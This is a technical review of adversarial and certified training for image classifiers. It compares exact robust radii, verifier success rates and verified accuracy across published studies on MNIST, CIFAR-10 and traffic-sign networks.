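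These 35 cases are not a fair sample of the 90, because searches on the normal network tended to finish when the adversarial examples were close. With the 35 removed from the overall averages, the average distance to the closest known adversarial example in the other 55 cases rose about threefold, from about 0.075 to about 0.227. Most of the normal network's distances in this group are unproven and probably a little too large, so the true factor may be somewhat higher.

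The radius shrank in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8% on average. If those seven started at the average distance, the other 28 radii must have grown about fivefold. Adversarial training minimises an average loss over all training images, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on each one. The 35 cases also come from at most ten images, and all seven exceptions could come from one image. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a defence needs testing on a large set of images, but their own set was small.

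They also asked whether the network had overfitted to the attack used in training. The distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack rose from 0.042 to 0.18, and the exact radius kept pace. The verifier improved on the attack's distance by an average of 12.3% on the normal network and 11.2% on the hardened one. If the network had only learned to confuse gradient attacks, the exact radius would have stayed at 0.039, and an attack distance of 0.18 would have overshot it by more than 360%.

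The exact radii already prove that the adversarial examples moved. The equal gap also shows that the attack worked about as well after adversarial training as before, so attack-based measurements of this defence weren't badly misleading. The gap isn't always equal. Marro and Lombardi found a larger gap on the adversarially trained network in all six of their comparisons, but the largest was 8.8%, far too small to produce a false fourfold gain.

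### Two training attacks on MNIST

Bosman and colleagues measured the effect on distributions of exact robust radii, counting misclassification into any wrong class. They trained new versions of the fully connected MNIST networks with the lowest and highest median radius, nn and relu_4_1024, using either the single-step fast gradient attack (FGSM) from a random start or projected gradient descent (PGD). The table shows the results alongside those for standard training. Its last two columns give the share of test images still classified correctly under a PGD attack.

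| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Mean radius | Smallest radius | Attacked at 0.2 | Attacked at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nn | Standard | 75.7% | 0.027 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| nn | FGSM, limit 0.2 | 91.0% | 0.174 | 0.007 | 44.4% | 8.1% |
| nn | PGD, limit 0.3 | 80.2% | 0.268 | 0.007 | 62.3% | 51.9% |
| relu_4_1024 | Standard | 94.1% | 0.068 | 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| relu_4_1024 | FGSM, limit 0.2 | 97.8% | 0.223 | 0.017 | 64.7% | 15.4% |
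| relu_4_1024 | PGD, limit 0.3 | 78.2% | 0.290 | 0.007 | 68.0% | 63.2% |

The brackets on the adversarially trained networks are only 0.003 wide on average, so the means are precise. The attack at 0.2 fools the standard version of relu_4_1024 on nearly every image, so almost none of its radii exceed 0.2. With either kind of adversarial training, the network's mean radius is above 0.2.

Bosman and colleagues were surprised that the whole distribution had shifted, not just its fragile end. But the lowest end moved least. For one test image, the PGD version of relu_4_1024 is still proven correct only for perturbations up to 0.007, less than two grey levels. As with standard training, a few tiny radii are to be expected in a network that misclassifies some images.

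The distribution of radii also changed shape. Among the images that the PGD version of relu_4_1024 classifies correctly, 87% withstood the attack at 0.2 and 81% at 0.3. For the FGSM version, the shares were 66% and 16%. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so these shares are upper limits on the share of images that are truly robust. Together with the means, they suggest that many radii lie just beyond the limit used in training. This would make sense, since training doesn't penalize adversarial examples beyond that limit. It would also explain why the test-image radii of all four adversarially trained networks failed the log-normal test, since the tail here seems to consist of small values, while a log-normal distribution has a tail of large ones.

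We can't tell from the table whether PGD is a better training attack than FGSM. The PGD networks were trained with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and for 100 passes through the data instead of 20. Either difference could account for their larger radii.

### What the extra distance costs

The mean radius covers only correctly classified images, so misclassifying difficult images can raise it. The PGD version of relu_4_1024 misclassified 23 of the 100 test images, and the FGSM version misclassified none. If we count each misclassified image as having a radius of zero, both versions average 0.223, so the extra distance from PGD only made up for the lost accuracy. For nn, PGD still has the highest average, at 0.206, compared with 0.155 for FGSM and 0.021 for standard training.

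PGD training lowered the test accuracy of relu_4_1024 by 16 points. The network did no better on its training images, classifying 78.0% of them correctly, so the problem was underfitting rather than poor generalisation. The limit of 0.3 doesn't explain the drop by itself, because the convolutional network convMedG still had 98.8% accuracy after training with the same limit. Mądry and colleagues had found that adversarial training needs networks with enough capacity, but relu_4_1024 has more weights than convMedG, so the cause may be its architecture or its training settings.

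The gains in accuracy also don't show that FGSM training improves accuracy in general, because Bosman and colleagues used existing standard networks but tuned the settings of the adversarial versions with an automatic search. An accuracy of 75.7% is very poor for MNIST, and better settings alone might have raised it.

Marro and Lombardi offer a cleaner comparison because they used the same common training settings for all networks on a dataset. Adversarial training with small limits (0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10) lowered accuracy in all six pairs of networks, by 1.6 to 5.1 points.

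### Where the brackets are too wide

Bosman and colleagues had ready-made versions of two convolutional MNIST networks that were trained with PGDK, a method they also class as adversarial training. One version of convMedG used a limit of 0.1 and another a limit of 0.3. The evidence at 0.3 is clear, even though at least one query inside the bracket failed for every test image. The mean radius is between 0.127 and 0.143 for the standard version and between 0.288 and 0.324 for the PGDK version, so it at least doubled, with no loss of accuracy.

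For the version trained at 0.1, the mean lies between 0.133 and 0.186, which overlaps with the standard version's range. Training could have changed the mean by anything from a 7% decrease to a 46% increase. For 16 test images, no query succeeded. Under a PGD attack at 0.2, this version kept 40.6% accuracy, compared with 10.8% for the standard one, which suggests an improvement but doesn't prove one.

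The result for the smaller network, convSmall, is borderline. Its mean rose from between 0.138 and 0.150 to between 0.159 and 0.196. The ranges don't overlap, but the first range leaves out six unsolved images, and the gain could be as small as 6%. The article is also inconsistent about convSmall, reporting no significant improvement and then, a few lines later, a significant difference between the means for its PGDK version.

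The next table gives the same kind of range for the colour-image networks, with test accuracy in brackets. FGSM and PGD training both used a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Network | Standard | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| gtsrb_6_256 | 0.008–0.013 (80.0%) | 0.023–0.042 (60.4%) | at least 0.027 (61.3%) |
| gtsrb_7_1024 | 0.007–0.017 (79.4%) | 0.014–0.042 (58.6%) | 0.015–0.044 (67.3%) |
| gtsrb_cnn_deep_game | 0–0.016 (92.7%) | 0–0.029 (85.7%) | 0–0.048 (79.3%) |
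| cifar_7_1024 | 0.002–0.010 (54.0%) | 0.036–0.053 (36.7%) | 0.006–0.029 (51.0%) |
| conv_big (CIFAR-10) | 0–0.007 (65.0%) | 0.010–0.034 (58.8%) | 0.010–0.056 (59.3%) |
| resnet_4b (CIFAR-10) | 0–0.004 (74.5%) | 0.017–0.044 (43.9%) | no radii published |

(One upper end is missing because the published bracket width for gtsrb_6_256 with PGD, 0.005, is too small to be right. Two thirds of its images had a failed query inside the bracket, which makes each of those brackets at least two grid steps wide and the average at least 0.0065.)

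Only gtsrb_6_256 supports a firm conclusion. Its mean radius rose by a factor of at least 1.8 with FGSM and 2.1 with PGD, while its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. If misclassified images are given a radius of zero, the mean still rises, from at most 0.011 to at least 0.016 with FGSM and 0.019 with PGD.

The ranges for gtsrb_7_1024 overlap slightly. For the convolutional traffic-sign network, the verifier did not prove any radius above zero for any training method. The nearest adversarial examples it found were farther away after adversarial training, but an attack provides the same kind of evidence. Training may have pushed adversarial examples away or just made the close ones harder to find.

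The CIFAR-10 figures look better than they are. On the adversarially trained networks, the verifier couldn't solve any query for 47% to 62% of the correctly classified images. The 0.036 for cifar_7_1024 with FGSM is an average over only 17 images, and that network misclassifies nearly two thirds of its test images. Adversarial training still helped on some images. A PGD attack at 4/255, or 0.016, fooled the standard resnet_4b on practically every test image. The FGSM-trained version has a mean proven radius of 0.017 on the 17 images that the verifier solved, so at least one of them is safe at a distance where the standard network nearly always fails.

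### Do proofs become harder or easier?

In 2017 adversarial training seemed to make proofs easier. Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on the hardened network but only 38 on the normal one. With L1 distance, it finished 64 on the hardened network and 6 on the normal one. This surprised Carlini and colleagues, who had expected the searches on the hardened network to take longer because they started from much larger distances.

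In 2025 Bosman and colleagues reported the opposite. On the network nn, timeouts rose from 3 with standard training to 209 with FGSM training and 178 with PGD. That is 69 and 59 times as many, but only about 8% of queries on the adversarially trained versions, judging by the published running times. On relu_4_1024, timeouts rose from 40 to 548 with FGSM and 227 with PGD, but the standard version also had 54 other errors, while the adversarially trained versions had one each. Counting both timeouts and errors, failures rose by factors of about 6 and 2.4. The average query took 25 minutes on both the PGD and standard versions.

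The conflict remains on a more comparable measure, the share of searches that reached their full precision. In Bosman and colleagues' results, this is the share of test images with no failed query inside the bracket.

| Network | Verifier | Standard | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, MNIST | Reluplex | 42% | 90% |
| Marro and Lombardi, MNIST A | MIPVerify | 95.4% | 99.6% |
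| Marro and Lombardi, MNIST B | MIPVerify | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Marro and Lombardi, MNIST C | MIPVerify | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Marro and Lombardi, CIFAR-10 A | MIPVerify | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Marro and Lombardi, CIFAR-10 B | MIPVerify | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| Marro and Lombardi, CIFAR-10 C | MIPVerify | 100% | 100% |
| Bosman and colleagues, nn | BaB | 95% | 69% (FGSM), 65% (PGD) |
| Bosman and colleagues, relu_4_1024 | BaB | 81% | 64% (FGSM), 69% (PGD) |

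MIPVerify is the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, and BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier. Proofs became easier in five of Marro and Lombardi's six pairs and no harder in the sixth, so the 2017 result is unlikely to be due to Reluplex or to one lucky training run. The 2025 result isn't specific to BaB either, since timeouts on gtsrb_6_256 with a different verifier, α,β-CROWN, rose from 70 to 620 with FGSM and to 598 with PGD.

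The verifiers could still be part of the cause, because none of these studies ran both an old and a new verifier on the same pair of networks. The studies also didn't vary network size and the training limit separately, so any explanation is conjecture.

Network size doesn't neatly separate the results. The network nn has 512 units, while Marro and Lombardi's CIFAR-10 A has 1,800, all in a single layer. Depth doesn't separate them either, since the 2017 network had three hidden layers and nn has two.

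The size of the tested changes fits the results better. Marro and Lombardi trained with limits of 0.05 and 2/255, and Bosman and colleagues with limits four to six times as large. Tjeng and colleagues got a definite answer for every test image on one adversarially trained network, again at a fairly small radius of 0.1. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) also reports that proofs for adversarially trained MNIST networks succeed less often as the radius grows. But the 2017 network doesn't fit this pattern, because its proofs became easier even though its adversarial examples moved out to about 0.2 on average.

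The linear model from earlier sections suggests why adversarial training could make proofs either easier or harder. Suppose it cuts all of a network's slopes to a quarter, including those that determine the input of each ReLU. If the margin stays the same, the exact radius grows fourfold. A search near the new radius must allow changes four times as large, but each ReLU's input responds to them a quarter as strongly. The two effects cancel, so about as many ReLUs are unstable as before. In a real network they won't cancel exactly, and the difficulty of proofs would depend on which effect is stronger.

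Carlini and colleagues tested one explanation. They suspected that the hardened network relied less on its ReLUs switching, so they counted how many units changed state between each image and its adversarial example. They found no significant difference between the two networks. But that count compares only two points, while a verifier must deal with every unit that could switch anywhere in the permitted region. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) found that the stability of the units and the number of zero weights both strongly affect how hard a proof is. Carlini and colleagues published neither quantity for their two networks, so fewer unstable units could still be the reason.

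## What do exact numbers show about training methods built for proofs?

Certified training makes robustness much easier to prove, and complete verifiers have shown that certified networks are more robust than their original certificates guaranteed. It is much less clear that they are more robust than adversarially trained networks. In one comparison on MNIST, a certified network is provably more robust by about a tenth of a percentage point. On colour images, adversarially trained networks are probably robust on more images in total, and they classify far more images correctly.

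### How a bound becomes a training goal

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest certified method still in wide use. It starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel may take, then computes a range for every unit from the ranges in the previous layer.

Here is the calculation for the two-pixel network from the first section,

g = 1 + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

at the input (0.5, 0.2) with a permitted change of 0.45. The first pixel can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.95 and the second from 0 to 0.65, so the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.95 and the second's between 0 and 0.6. This gives the crude bound from the first section: g is at least −0.2, while its true minimum is 0.1.

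With two classes, the usual training loss for a margin g is ln(1 + e^(−g)). This loss is 0.64 for the true worst case, 0.80 for the interval bound, and 0.31 for a gradient attack that stalls at g = 1, as in the earlier example. Adversarial training minimizes the loss from the attack, while IBP training minimizes the loss from the interval bound.

A lower bound on the margin can improve without any gain in robustness. At this radius the first unit contributes nothing to the bound, because its lowest possible output is 0, so a penalty on large weights could remove it without lowering the bound. The certified radius would stay at 0.4, but the exact radius would drop from 0.475 to 0.4, so the certificate would become exact because the network had become less robust.

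If training also halves the weight on the second unit, the margin becomes 1 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which never falls below zero for valid pixels. No change to this image can then fool the network, but the network can no longer recognise the second class. Real training has to balance such effects over thousands of images.

Training with tighter bounds often gives worse networks. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports that other researchers attribute this to loss surfaces that are less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Most recent methods keep the crude intervals and combine them with an attack. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. With equal weights, the average in the example is 0.56, closer to the true 0.64 than either loss alone. But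 such an average is not an upper bound, so a verifier has to supply the proof after training.

### More robust than the certificates showed

Tjeng and colleagues ran the first large check of certified networks with a complete verifier. In the table, "LP" means training on a bound from linear programming, Kolter and Wong's method. "SDP" means training on a bound from semidefinite programming, a different relaxation used by Raghunathan and colleagues. All errors are shares of the full test set and include images that the network misclassifies without any change. The last column gives the best previously proven limit on the error. For the LP and SDP networks, this limit comes from the same kind of bound that the training minimised.

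| Training and network | Radius | Clean error | Error under attack | Exact error, or bracket | Earlier limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| LP, small convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| LP, large convolutional | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
| Adversarial, small convolutional | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | none |
| Adversarial, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 15.41% |
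| SDP, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| LP, small convolutional | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| LP, small convolutional | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| LP, large convolutional | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 41.98% |
| LP, small convolutional | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| LP, small convolutional | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 53.59% |
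| LP, residual | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

The best-known result was the 4.38% in the first row, for Kolter and Wong's own MNIST classifier, which has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 units and 4,804 ReLUs. Their certificate could not prove that 582 of the 10,000 test images were safe. The complete verifier showed that 144 of those were safe and the other 438 were errors.

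All ten networks with an earlier limit on their error were more robust than that limit showed. For the small LP networks on MNIST, the certificate overstated the error by 1.4 percentage points at a radius of 0.1 and by 13.5 points at 0.4. Certificates could also rank networks in the wrong order. At a radius of 0.3, the small LP network's certified error was 7 points lower than the large one's, but its true error is at least 1.6 points higher.

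The true error is least certain for the SDP network, because the verifier timed out on 16% of the images. Raghunathan and colleagues' method had certified 372 of these, so the two methods together put the true error between 14.4% and 27.1%. Tjeng and colleagues also tested a copy of the network after setting 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. Its clean error was almost unchanged at 4.22%, and its true error was between 15.0% and 18.3%. Because the copy is a different network, this only suggests that the original's true error is nearer the low end of its range.

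The two small convolutional networks for a radius of 0.1 share one architecture, so they allow a fair comparison of training methods. The LP network's adversarial error is exactly 4.38%, while the adversarially trained network's is between 4.21% and 7.21%. The LP network could therefore be much more robust or very slightly less robust. It makes twice as many errors on unchanged images as the other network.

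The proofs differed far more clearly, taking 3.5 seconds per image on the LP network and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. On average, the verifier could not rule out a switch for 121 ReLUs in the LP network and 546 in the other. It needed no case splits for more than 95% of images on the LP network.

This stability depended closely on the training radius. When Tjeng and colleagues allowed changes just beyond 0.102, the number of possibly unstable units in the LP network rose sharply. A network like this can be quick to check at its training radius but much slower at the larger radii that a search for exact distances must also test.

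### Training units to stay on or off

Xiao and colleagues aimed at stability directly. During adversarial training they computed a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input and added the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss. If the bounds are −2 and 2, the unit may switch, and the penalty is almost 1. If they are 0.5 and 2, the unit stays on, and the penalty is −0.96. Because the penalty changes smoothly, training can follow its slope towards stable units. The method doesn't minimise a bound on the worst-case loss, so it isn't certified training in the strict sense, but it serves the same purpose.

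The first measures were simpler: a penalty on large weights, the removal of tiny weights, and the removal of ReLUs that rarely switch between active and inactive across the training images. The table shows the results for MNIST at a radius of 0.1, with each row adding one step to the row above. The highest possible robust accuracy is the share of images for which neither an attack nor the verifier found an adversarial example.

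| Training | Clean accuracy | Unstable ReLUs per image | Proven robust | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19% | 96% |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 95.25% |
| + tiny weights removed | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 94.93% |
| + idle ReLUs removed | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 94.45% |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 94.38% |

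The verifier had an hour per image for the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the other rows. Proven accuracy rises from 19% to 94%, but the highest possible robust accuracy falls slightly, so the table is no evidence that the networks became more robust. In the last step, the stability penalty raised proven accuracy by 2.75 points and made the final solving stage 13 times as fast. True robust accuracy may have fallen by as much as 0.12 points or risen by as much as 2.80.

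Adding the penalty seems to help most on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where proven accuracy nearly tripled from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this mainly to faster proofs, and their other figures support this explanation. The network without the penalty kept 31.28% accuracy under attack, while the verifier's counterexamples show that the network with the penalty has a robust accuracy of at most 22.74%. True robust accuracy may therefore have fallen by as much as 11 points, from 31.28% to 20.27%. Clean accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%.

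### Verified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Verified accuracy has improved greatly since the results of Tjeng and colleagues. The best 2026 figures for ReLU networks are 94.0% on MNIST at 0.3 (up from 75.8%), 65.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (up from 49.8%) and 35.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (up from 22.4%).

These numbers come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Its method, AD-CERT, starts with an adversarially trained teacher network. A second network learns to give adversarial examples the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the unchanged images, while an IBP loss keeps its robustness provable. The paper builds on a 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, which retrained eight methods under common settings. Both studies used a seven-layer convolutional network and a complete verifier.

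The table compares AD-CERT with IBP and with EDAC, a refined form of adversarial training. TinyImageNet is a set of 64-by-64-pixel colour photographs. The gap is the share of images with neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial example.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Verified | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | EDAC | 99.58% | 98.95% | – | – |
| | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% | 0.01 |
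| | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | – | – |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% | 0.50 |
| | AD-CERT | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | – | – |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 |
| | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | – | – |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20 |
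| | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | – | – |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% | 0.02 |
| | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 |

Mao and colleagues list EDAC's verified accuracy as roughly zero, but they tried only the first ten images in each setting, and no proof finished within 1,000 seconds. Unfinished proofs are not evidence that the images are vulnerable, so the table leaves those cells empty. The proofs probably failed partly because EDAC networks have many unstable units. In random samples around MNIST images at 0.1, an EDAC network had about three times as many as an IBP network.

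IBP leaves almost no gap on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but its network is much less robust. At most 56.1% of images are safe on the IBP network, compared with at least 65.1% on the AD-CERT network. AD-CERT gives the IBP loss a weight of only 1% in that setting, so a small amount of training for provability was enough for the verifier to prove that many images safe.

Giving the IBP loss too little weight also lowers verified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues reduced that weight in steps from 5% to 0.05%. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as the weight fell, while verified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. We would expect verified accuracy to fall while accuracy under attack rises if the networks were becoming harder to verify rather than less robust.

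A ranking by verified accuracy therefore reflects both how robust the networks are and how easy their robustness is to prove. Melis and colleagues compared their method, AD-CERT, with CC-DIST, a rival that De Palma published in 2026, which they retrained under the same settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT had 65.20% verified accuracy and CC-DIST had 59.80%. But CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack, at 69.97% compared with 68.38%. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between its two figures, so the difference could be anything from 8.6 points in favour of AD-CERT to 4.8 points in favour of CC-DIST.

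Some of the published leads are also tiny. Melis and colleagues describe their MNIST gains as modest but consistent. Over the best earlier result, the gain is 0.01 points at a radius of 0.1 and 0.03 points at 0.3, which is one image and three images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AD-CERT leads MTL-IBP by 0.43 points, while MTL-IBP's own result had a standard deviation of 0.90 points over three training runs. (SortNet, a network built from different units instead of ReLUs, is well ahead of both there, with 40.39%.)

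Tuning can account for leads of this size. Mao and colleagues used better settings to raise plain IBP's result on MNIST at 0.3 from the published 93.10% to 93.80%. The best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 points in the literature to 0.15 under equal conditions.

### Larger radii, or easier proofs?

In one comparison, on MNIST at 0.3, certified networks are definitely more robust than a network trained with ordinary projected gradient descent. An attack reduced that network's accuracy to 93.83%, so its true robust accuracy can't be higher. AD-CERT has a verified accuracy of 93.98%, and TAPS has 93.95%. The margin is only 12 to 15 images, and each figure comes from a single training run. EDAC, a better form of adversarial training, kept 95.02% accuracy under attack, so it may well be more robust than both.

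Mao and colleagues also reported that certified training gave 36.11% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 35.93% for training with projected gradient descent. That result depended on how long they had trained the projected gradient descent network. Melis and colleagues trained one with the same kind of attack for 30 passes through the data instead of 240, and it kept 42.55% accuracy.

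EDAC has the higher accuracy under attack in all five settings of the table. The AD-CERT networks could still be more robust if the attacks missed enough adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the attack found adversarial examples for 16.76% of all images on the EDAC network. Another 4.03% of images would have to be vulnerable to bring that network down to AD-CERT's 68.39%, in which case the attack would have missed 19% of all vulnerable images. The same calculation gives 14% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13% for TinyImageNet, and 39% and 8% for MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3.

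A strong attack could miss that many vulnerable images, but that would be a poor result. Thorough attacks missed at most about 19% of vulnerable images on the six adversarially trained networks of Zhang and colleagues, so adversarial training probably protects more images in most of these settings. Nobody has proven this for networks of this size.

Certified training lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, but by more on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network of the same architecture classifies 91.3% of images correctly. Training for a radius of 2/255 lowers this to 89.2% with EDAC and 79.2% with AD-CERT. Training for 8/255 lowers it to 79.0% with EDAC and 53.7% with AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet, accuracy falls from 48.0% with standard training to 46.8% with EDAC and 40.1% with AD-CERT.

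The answer about radii changes if we count only the images that a network classifies correctly, as most studies of exact radii do. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, at least 67% of AD-CERT's correctly classified images have a radius of 8/255 or more, compared with at most 54% of EDAC's. At 2/255, the share is at least 82% for AD-CERT and at most 81% for EDAC. In both cases, certified training provably gives a larger share of radii at or above the limit. On MNIST and TinyImageNet, the ranges overlap.

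Much of that advantage probably comes from leaving out misclassified images, as with some of the adversarially trained networks in the previous section. EDAC's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set is 25 percentage points higher at 8/255, and many of the extra images it classifies correctly presumably have small radii. If we give misclassified images a radius of zero, the share of images with radii above 8/255 is at most 37% for AD-CERT and 42% for EDAC, unless the attack missed some adversarial examples for EDAC.

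Certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six of them on MNIST at 0.3 and found 452 test images that the verifier could not certify for any network. All six networks were certified on 9,180 images. If the failures were independent, we would expect these counts to be 0 and 6,816. The networks share an architecture and a training set, which may explain part of the overlap, but Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern with other architectures and datasets. They suggest that some images are inherently harder to certify.

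## Are some classes easier to attack than others?

Some classes are easier to attack than others, even on networks that recognise all classes almost equally well. On three small MNIST networks with standard training, most pairs of digits have clearly different distributions of exact robust radii. The pattern varies between networks. The evidence that some classes are fragile regardless of the network comes mainly from colour images and doesn't use exact radii.

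The exact radii come from the 2024 study by Bosman and colleagues, who used the networks net, net_256x4 and relu_4_1024. They randomly picked 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit, again leaving out misclassified ones. Timeouts or memory errors affected about 2% of cases.

### Distance from a class and distance to a class

Bosman and colleagues first grouped the exact robust radii by true digit. They define robust recall as robust accuracy within one class. It extends recall, the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 eights correctly, and 60 of those 90 have a robust radius of at least 0.04. Its recall for 8 is 90%, and its robust recall at 0.04 is 60%.

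They also measured the targeted radius from images of the digit 9 to each of the other nine digits. A confusion matrix counts how often a network mistakes each class for each other class, such as how many unaltered 9s it classifies as 4s. The targeted radii add how far the remaining 9s are from being classified as 4s. Computing time limited this part to one digit, and they chose 9 because Zhang and Evans (2018) had found in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* that its error rates varied especially widely between wrong classes.

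### Equal recall, unequal radii

Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the digits on each network. The table shows how many pairs of digits have test-image radii that differ significantly at the 5% level. The last column uses a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests.

| Network | Test recall, worst to best digit | Pairs that differ, out of 45 | Pairs that pass the stricter limit |
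|---|---|---|---|
| net | 96.8% to 99.0% | 33 | at least 25 |
| net_256x4 | 95.9% to 99.1% | 38 | at least 31 |
| relu_4_1024 | 82.9% to 99.7% | 36 | at least 26 |

(Both studies by this group give net a test accuracy of 99.6%. That can't be right if its best digit has a recall of 99.0%. The class figures average 97.8%.)

Recall varies by 17 points between digits on relu_4_1024 and by only two to three points on the other two networks, yet all three have about the same number of digit pairs with differing radii. On net, the digits 5 and 7 both have a training recall of 99.7%, but their radii differ on both training and test images (p < 0.0005 for each). Checking only whether the network is equally accurate on all digits would miss this difference.

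Conversely, on relu_4_1024, recall is 93.1% for the digit 4 and 82.9% for the digit 8, but the test found no significant difference between the radii of their correctly classified images (p = 0.32). The network still does worse on 8s overall because it misclassifies a larger share of them even without an attack.

### How much of this could be chance?

Depending on the network, 33 to 38 of the 45 comparisons between digits are significant at the 5% level. About two would be significant by chance if all digits had the same distribution. The comparisons aren't independent, since each digit appears in nine of them, but dividing the 5% threshold by 45 guards against false positives without requiring independence. At least 25 pairs per network pass that stricter threshold.

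These differences are large. With 100 images per digit, a p-value below 0.0005 requires a radius at which the shares of images that are still safe differ by at least 29 percentage points between the two digits. In the log-normal model from earlier sections, typical radii would have to differ by a factor of about 1.45 to produce that gap.

Smaller differences are easy to miss, as in the comparison of training and test images, because a gap must be about 19 points to be significant even at the ordinary 5% limit. A pair may therefore differ by an amount that matters without differing significantly. On relu_4_1024, nine pairs don't differ significantly on test images and nine don't on training images, but only two pairs are in both groups. The digits 5 and 6 are the only pair that didn't differ significantly on any network, for either set of images.

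Bosman and colleagues write that the distributions for different digits were significantly different. That is too sweeping, since 28 of the 135 comparisons on test images were not significant. A bigger weakness is that each network was trained only once. The tests support the claim that digits differ in robustness on these three trained networks, but different digits could be fragile if the networks were retrained.

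### Which wrong class is nearest?

The distance from a 9 also depends on which digit the attack targets. On test images, the distances differ significantly for 29 of the 36 pairs of target digits on net, 30 on net_256x4 and 33 on relu_4_1024. The significance test assumes two independent samples, but here both come from the same 9s. A paired test, which compares the two distances for each image, would suit the data better and could probably detect smaller differences.

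Visual similarity may explain why some classes are easier to attack than others. Zhang and Evans trained a convolutional MNIST network with Kolter and Wong's certified method. For each pair of digits, they recorded the share of images of one digit that they could not certify against being misclassified as the other at a radius of 0.2. The share was 10% for 9s turning into 4s and 0.26% for 1s turning into 9s. They noted that digits that look more alike appeared to be more vulnerable.

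On the network called net, however, the distances from 9 to 0, 3, 4 and 7 are statistically indistinguishable on test images, although a 9 looks much more like a 4 than like a 0. On the other two networks, the distances to 0 and 4 differ, with p below 0.0005. So how similar two digits look to a person doesn't determine the order of the target distances on every network.

The distances from 9 to 6 on net also spread much more widely than on relu_4_1024 and appear to form three clusters, which Bosman and colleagues leave unexplained. Unfinished searches might be the cause, because every search tries the same radii first, so the lower bounds recorded after failures would cluster at a few values. Searches failed in 2% of cases, or roughly 200 times over the whole study. That would be enough to distort one distribution of about 100 images if many of the failures were in it, but Bosman and colleagues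 don't say which distributions the failures affected.

How vulnerable a class's images are to attack may also depend on how often the network wrongly assigns other images to that class. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, 2024) reports that this has a significant effect.

### A property of the data or of the network?

Bosman and colleagues also compared the three networks with one another on each digit, and all 30 comparisons on test images were significant. This does not by itself show that the ranking of digits varies between networks, because a network with larger radii on every digit would produce the same result. But they also report that one network can be more robust than another on one digit and less robust on a different digit. The differences between digits also vary by network. The radii of 2s and 3s are indistinguishable on net and net_256x4 (p = 0.56 and 0.52), but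 clearly different on relu_4_1024.

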